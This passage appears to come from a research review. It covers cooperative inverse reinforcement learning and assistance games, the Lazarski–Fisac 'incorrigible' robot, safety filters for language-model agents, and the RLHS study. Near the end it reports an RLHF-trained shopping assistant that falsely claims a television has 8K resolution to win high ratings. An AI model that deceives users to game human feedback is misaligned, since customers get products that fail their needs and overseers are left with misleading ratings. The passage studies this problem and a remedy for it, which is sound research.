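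With five people in the room, the rate fell to 11 predictions per second, still fast enough for a wheeled robot to move among them at an average of 0.7 m/s. At first, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so Lu and colleagues stopped the software from predicting fast movement for anyone standing still. They attributed near misses to tracking errors and flaws in the model of the person, and suggested adding protection like FaSTrack's. People often changed course in response to the robot, but the model did not account for this.

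## How can a machine learn what a person wants from what the person does?

The drones in the last section avoided people by predicting where they were walking. A robot that helps someone cook has to work out what the person is making, and the person may act in ways that make this easier. The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), instead treats the person as an expert working alone and finds a reward that would explain the expert's actions.

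*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using IRL for value alignment. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone making their morning coffee would want coffee for itself. And making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because a good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) is a game for two players, a person and a robot. At each step, both players act and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. In a kitchen, θ could be the recipe. The robot starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. Both players earn more reward if the person teaches and the robot learns, although the rules don't require them to.

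In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. An expert working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects expert behavior, and starts with every θ equally likely, would learn only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.04 less than the expert's, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

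### Beliefs about beliefs

To teach well, the person has to think about what the robot believes. The robot then has to consider what the person thinks it believes, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of strategies can avoid this regress, but only if both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies before the game.

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues replaced those assumptions with a model of teaching from cognitive science. In that model, a teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right idea, and the learner interprets them knowing why the teacher picked them. Fisac and colleagues call a person who teaches this way *pedagogic* and a robot that learns this way *pragmatic*. The paper won a Blue Sky award at the 2017 International Symposium on Robotics Research in Chile. In a plain-language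 summary, Fisac compared the robot to "a keen apprentice."

In each turn, the person sees the robot's action a_R before choosing an action a_H. The choice follows the Boltzmann model, with β as the person's rationality:

$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)}$$

Here s is the state of the kitchen and b is the robot's belief. Q is the total reward the team can expect from this point on. It depends on b because a robot with a more accurate belief will help more later. An action that does nothing for the meal can therefore have a high Q if it corrects the robot's belief. The person can't see b, so Fisac and colleagues assume people estimate it from the robot's behavior. They treat mistakes in the estimate as part of the noise in people's choices.

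The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

It then chooses the action with the highest expected value, averaging over the possible goals and the person's likely responses:

$$a_R^*=\arg\max_{a_R}\sum_{\theta,\,a_H} b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\,Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)$$

These definitions are circular. The value Q of a person's action depends on the belief b′ that the action will produce, b′ depends on how likely the action was under each goal, and that likelihood depends on Q. A *fixed point* is a solution in which all three are consistent, so the person chooses sensible signals for this robot and the robot interprets them correctly. The algorithm works backward from the end of the task and finds a fixed point at each step.

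### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tested the solution in a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. In their example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the person waits.

A *literal* robot, which uses standard IRL, assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad could then wait and leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting doesn't help to separate the two recipes. A pragmatic robot assumes that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear. For illustration, suppose the robot's belief in soup is 20 percent, and the person would wait with probability 0.8 if they wanted soup and 0.1 if they wanted salad. After the wait, the belief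 in soup becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 0.67$$

The literal robot stays at 20 percent and never completes the soup.

They also simulated a game with four recipes, in which the robot began with no preference among them:

| Simulated person's rationality | Success with standard IRL | Success with the pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
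| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The method helps little at β = 1, because the person's choices are too random to convey much. It was tested only on a simulated person who followed exactly the model that the robot assumed. The comparison also changed both players at once, since the person taught the robot in one condition and ignored its learning in the other.

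*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) varied the person's and the robot's behavior separately in a similar cooking game with four recipes. When a perfectly rational person taught, even a literal robot helped make the right dish every time, as long as it assumed the person was perfectly rational. When a rational person did not teach, every type of robot succeeded between 67 and 74 percent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the person's teaching. The robot's interpretation also mattered in some cases. With a person who taught, a literal robot that expected noisy choices succeeded only 75 percent of the time, while pragmatic robots succeeded at least 96 percent of the time.

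### Choosing a convention and computing it

There may be more than one fixed point. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red to ask for red is the obvious convention, but pressing red to ask for blue is also a fixed point if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the option that stands out, and the 2017 algorithm had no general way to do the same.

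The 2016 method also requires a lot of computation. It turns the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, who has to choose a rule that assigns the person an action for every possible goal. With three possible actions and six recipes as possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules to consider at each step, for every action the robot might take.

Malik and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Given a candidate plan for the robot, the planner can calculate the person's best response for each recipe directly, without searching through all the rules. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works with other models of human choice, as long as the choices depend on Q. But planning under uncertainty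 remains hard in general, and the computing time still rises steeply with the number of ingredients.

### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They proved a ranking that holds for any game with a shared reward:

1. A teaching person with a pragmatic robot does best.
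2. A teaching person with a literal robot comes next.
3. A person who isn't teaching does no better than that with a literal robot.
4. A person who isn't teaching does worst with a pragmatic robot.

Neighboring pairs in the ranking can tie. Each robot is by definition the best partner for the person it expects, which proves the first and last steps. The middle step holds because Milli and Dragan assume that teaching a literal robot never lowers the team's score. A literal robot is therefore the safer choice in the worst case, but the ranking doesn't show which robot is better on average.

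A block-building game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) helps show what the average depends on. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, and then the robot adds the last. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other possible shape needs two at the side.

Suppose the robot is 80 percent sure that the person wants an L, and the person puts a block at the side. This is the only correct move for the other shape and one of two correct moves for the L. Even if a literal robot assumes that the person is perfectly rational, its belief in the other shape rises from 20 to only 33 percent, so it puts its block on top and completes an L. If the person starts with a block on top, the result is also an L, so someone who wants the other shape cannot get it. Lazarski and Fisac call the limit of 33 percent an *inference ceiling*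 and describe the robot as *incorrigible*, because the person cannot correct it in time.

When a person puts a block at the side, a pragmatic robot infers that they want the other shape, because someone who wanted an L would have made that clear by putting the block on top. Placing the top block first doesn't make the L harder to build, since it can be built in either order. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning solves the game whenever each goal has its own signal that the person can give without any loss. The computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. Their proof applies to perfectly rational players, and they tested the method on simulated blocks, not on people.

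They also reply to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even when its model of them is wrong. That is true of the block game, where a person can get either shape by making the right move. But someone who wants an L and doesn't know the convention may put the first block at the side. If the person wants an L 80 percent of the time, and a person who isn't teaching picks at random between equally good moves, the success rates are:

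| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person does not teach | 80% | 60% |

With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is better only if more than half of its users teach.

Milli and Dragan's evidence on real people favors the literal robot. They used recordings of 60 participants who had walked a character across colored tiles, some safe and some dangerous. One group earned points only for their own route, while the other also earned points if a learner did well after watching them. The literal robot inferred which colors were safe better than the pragmatic robot did, even from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant. Only 70 percent of those trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. This mixture explains part of the pragmatic robot's poor result, but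 in simulation it lowered the robot's accuracy only to 90 percent, which would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

The pragmatic robot's inferences didn't improve when it was given a model that predicted people's moves more accurately. Milli and Dragan showed that one model can be better than another at predicting actions from goals but worse at inferring goals from actions.

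A pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more favorable to pragmatic robots. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, and the pragmatic one did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were fewer. Ten of the twelve preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot would treat their actions as teaching, and ten of the twelve had technical backgrounds.

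A robot can also estimate how a person is communicating, much as the Berkeley drones estimated β. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues studied advice about which mushrooms to pick. A speaker thinking only about the next choice might say to take the red one, while a speaker planning further ahead might say that blue ones are bad. Their program inferred both the speaker's preferences and how far ahead they were planning, which made it less vulnerable to a wrong model of the speaker. In an online experiment, it recovered people's preferences from what they said.

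### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers now usually call CIRL problems *assistance games*. Earlier experiments with them had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see a blueprint of the house.

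A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a separate search program uses these predictions to plan. In simulation, the assistant reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions.

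Real people also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable partly by leaving out the 2017 fixed point. They built a model of the person, using recordings of five people and a planning program, then trained the best assistant for that model. The model includes teaching only as much as the recorded people taught. No one has to agree on a convention in advance, but an assistant trained this way may do badly with people who behave differently from those five.

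*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses the convention problem by letting both players learn from repeated games. Its efficient algorithms guarantee that, over time, the average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most researchers believe is false.

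### From robots to AI systems in general

Fisac and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the short-term problem of helping robots understand their users and the long-term problem of aligning advanced AI were "inherently coupled." They predicted that progress on understanding users would help with alignment. Fisac has since tested this by applying methods from robotics to language models.

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values, which an AI system should satisfy as well as it can, from critical needs, which it must never violate. In one example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to get a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot should therefore specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

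Bajcsy and Fisac treated the conversation as a safety game like the one for drones, in which the opponent does the worst that the person might plausibly do. They put a safety filter on the AI system's outputs and proved that the filter works if it starts from a safe state and correctly predicts whether its fallback responses will succeed, and if the person stays within the assumed range of behavior.

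These conditions are much harder to check for a conversation than for a drone, which can measure its own height. The theorem also defines failure as a state the AI system detects as failure, so a chatbot could satisfy the theorem and still hurt someone without detecting it.

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues built filters of this kind for language models that drove a simulated car, shopped online or advised a driver. Most existing guardrails only block dangerous outputs, but refusing to steer a fast-moving car can cause a crash. They trained each filter with the discounted safety update from Fisac's 2019 work, so that it learned to detect danger and choose a safer action. In all three settings, the filters detected danger more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels or immediate outcomes, without making the models worse at their tasks.

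The training requires a simulator in which the model can repeatedly crash or go bankrupt, and a numerical measure of how close it is to failure, but few conversations have either. The method also treats the person as part of the environment and leaves out the worst-case opponent used in the 2024 paper, so its results don't show that the filter would work with unusual or hostile users.

The Princeton work on values starts from a weakness in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a television has the 8K resolution the customer wants. In CIRL, the robot learns what a person wants from the person's actions, but a model trained with RLHF can distort that kind of evidence by misleading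 the person.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues, including Fisac and Griffiths, simulated the outcome of each conversation before collecting the rating. The rater learns, for example, whether the television met the customer's requirement. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

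They tested the trained shopping assistants with 200 people. They scored true benefit as −1 for a purchase that fails the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

| | Standard RLHF | Feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
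| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have missed the harm. The model trained on simulated outcomes also did better on general tests of truthfulness and privacy, although its training covered only shopping.

Liang and colleagues trained small assistant models from 2023 and 2024, using a larger language model in place of human raters. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, but they acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect, which matter more in advice about health or careers.
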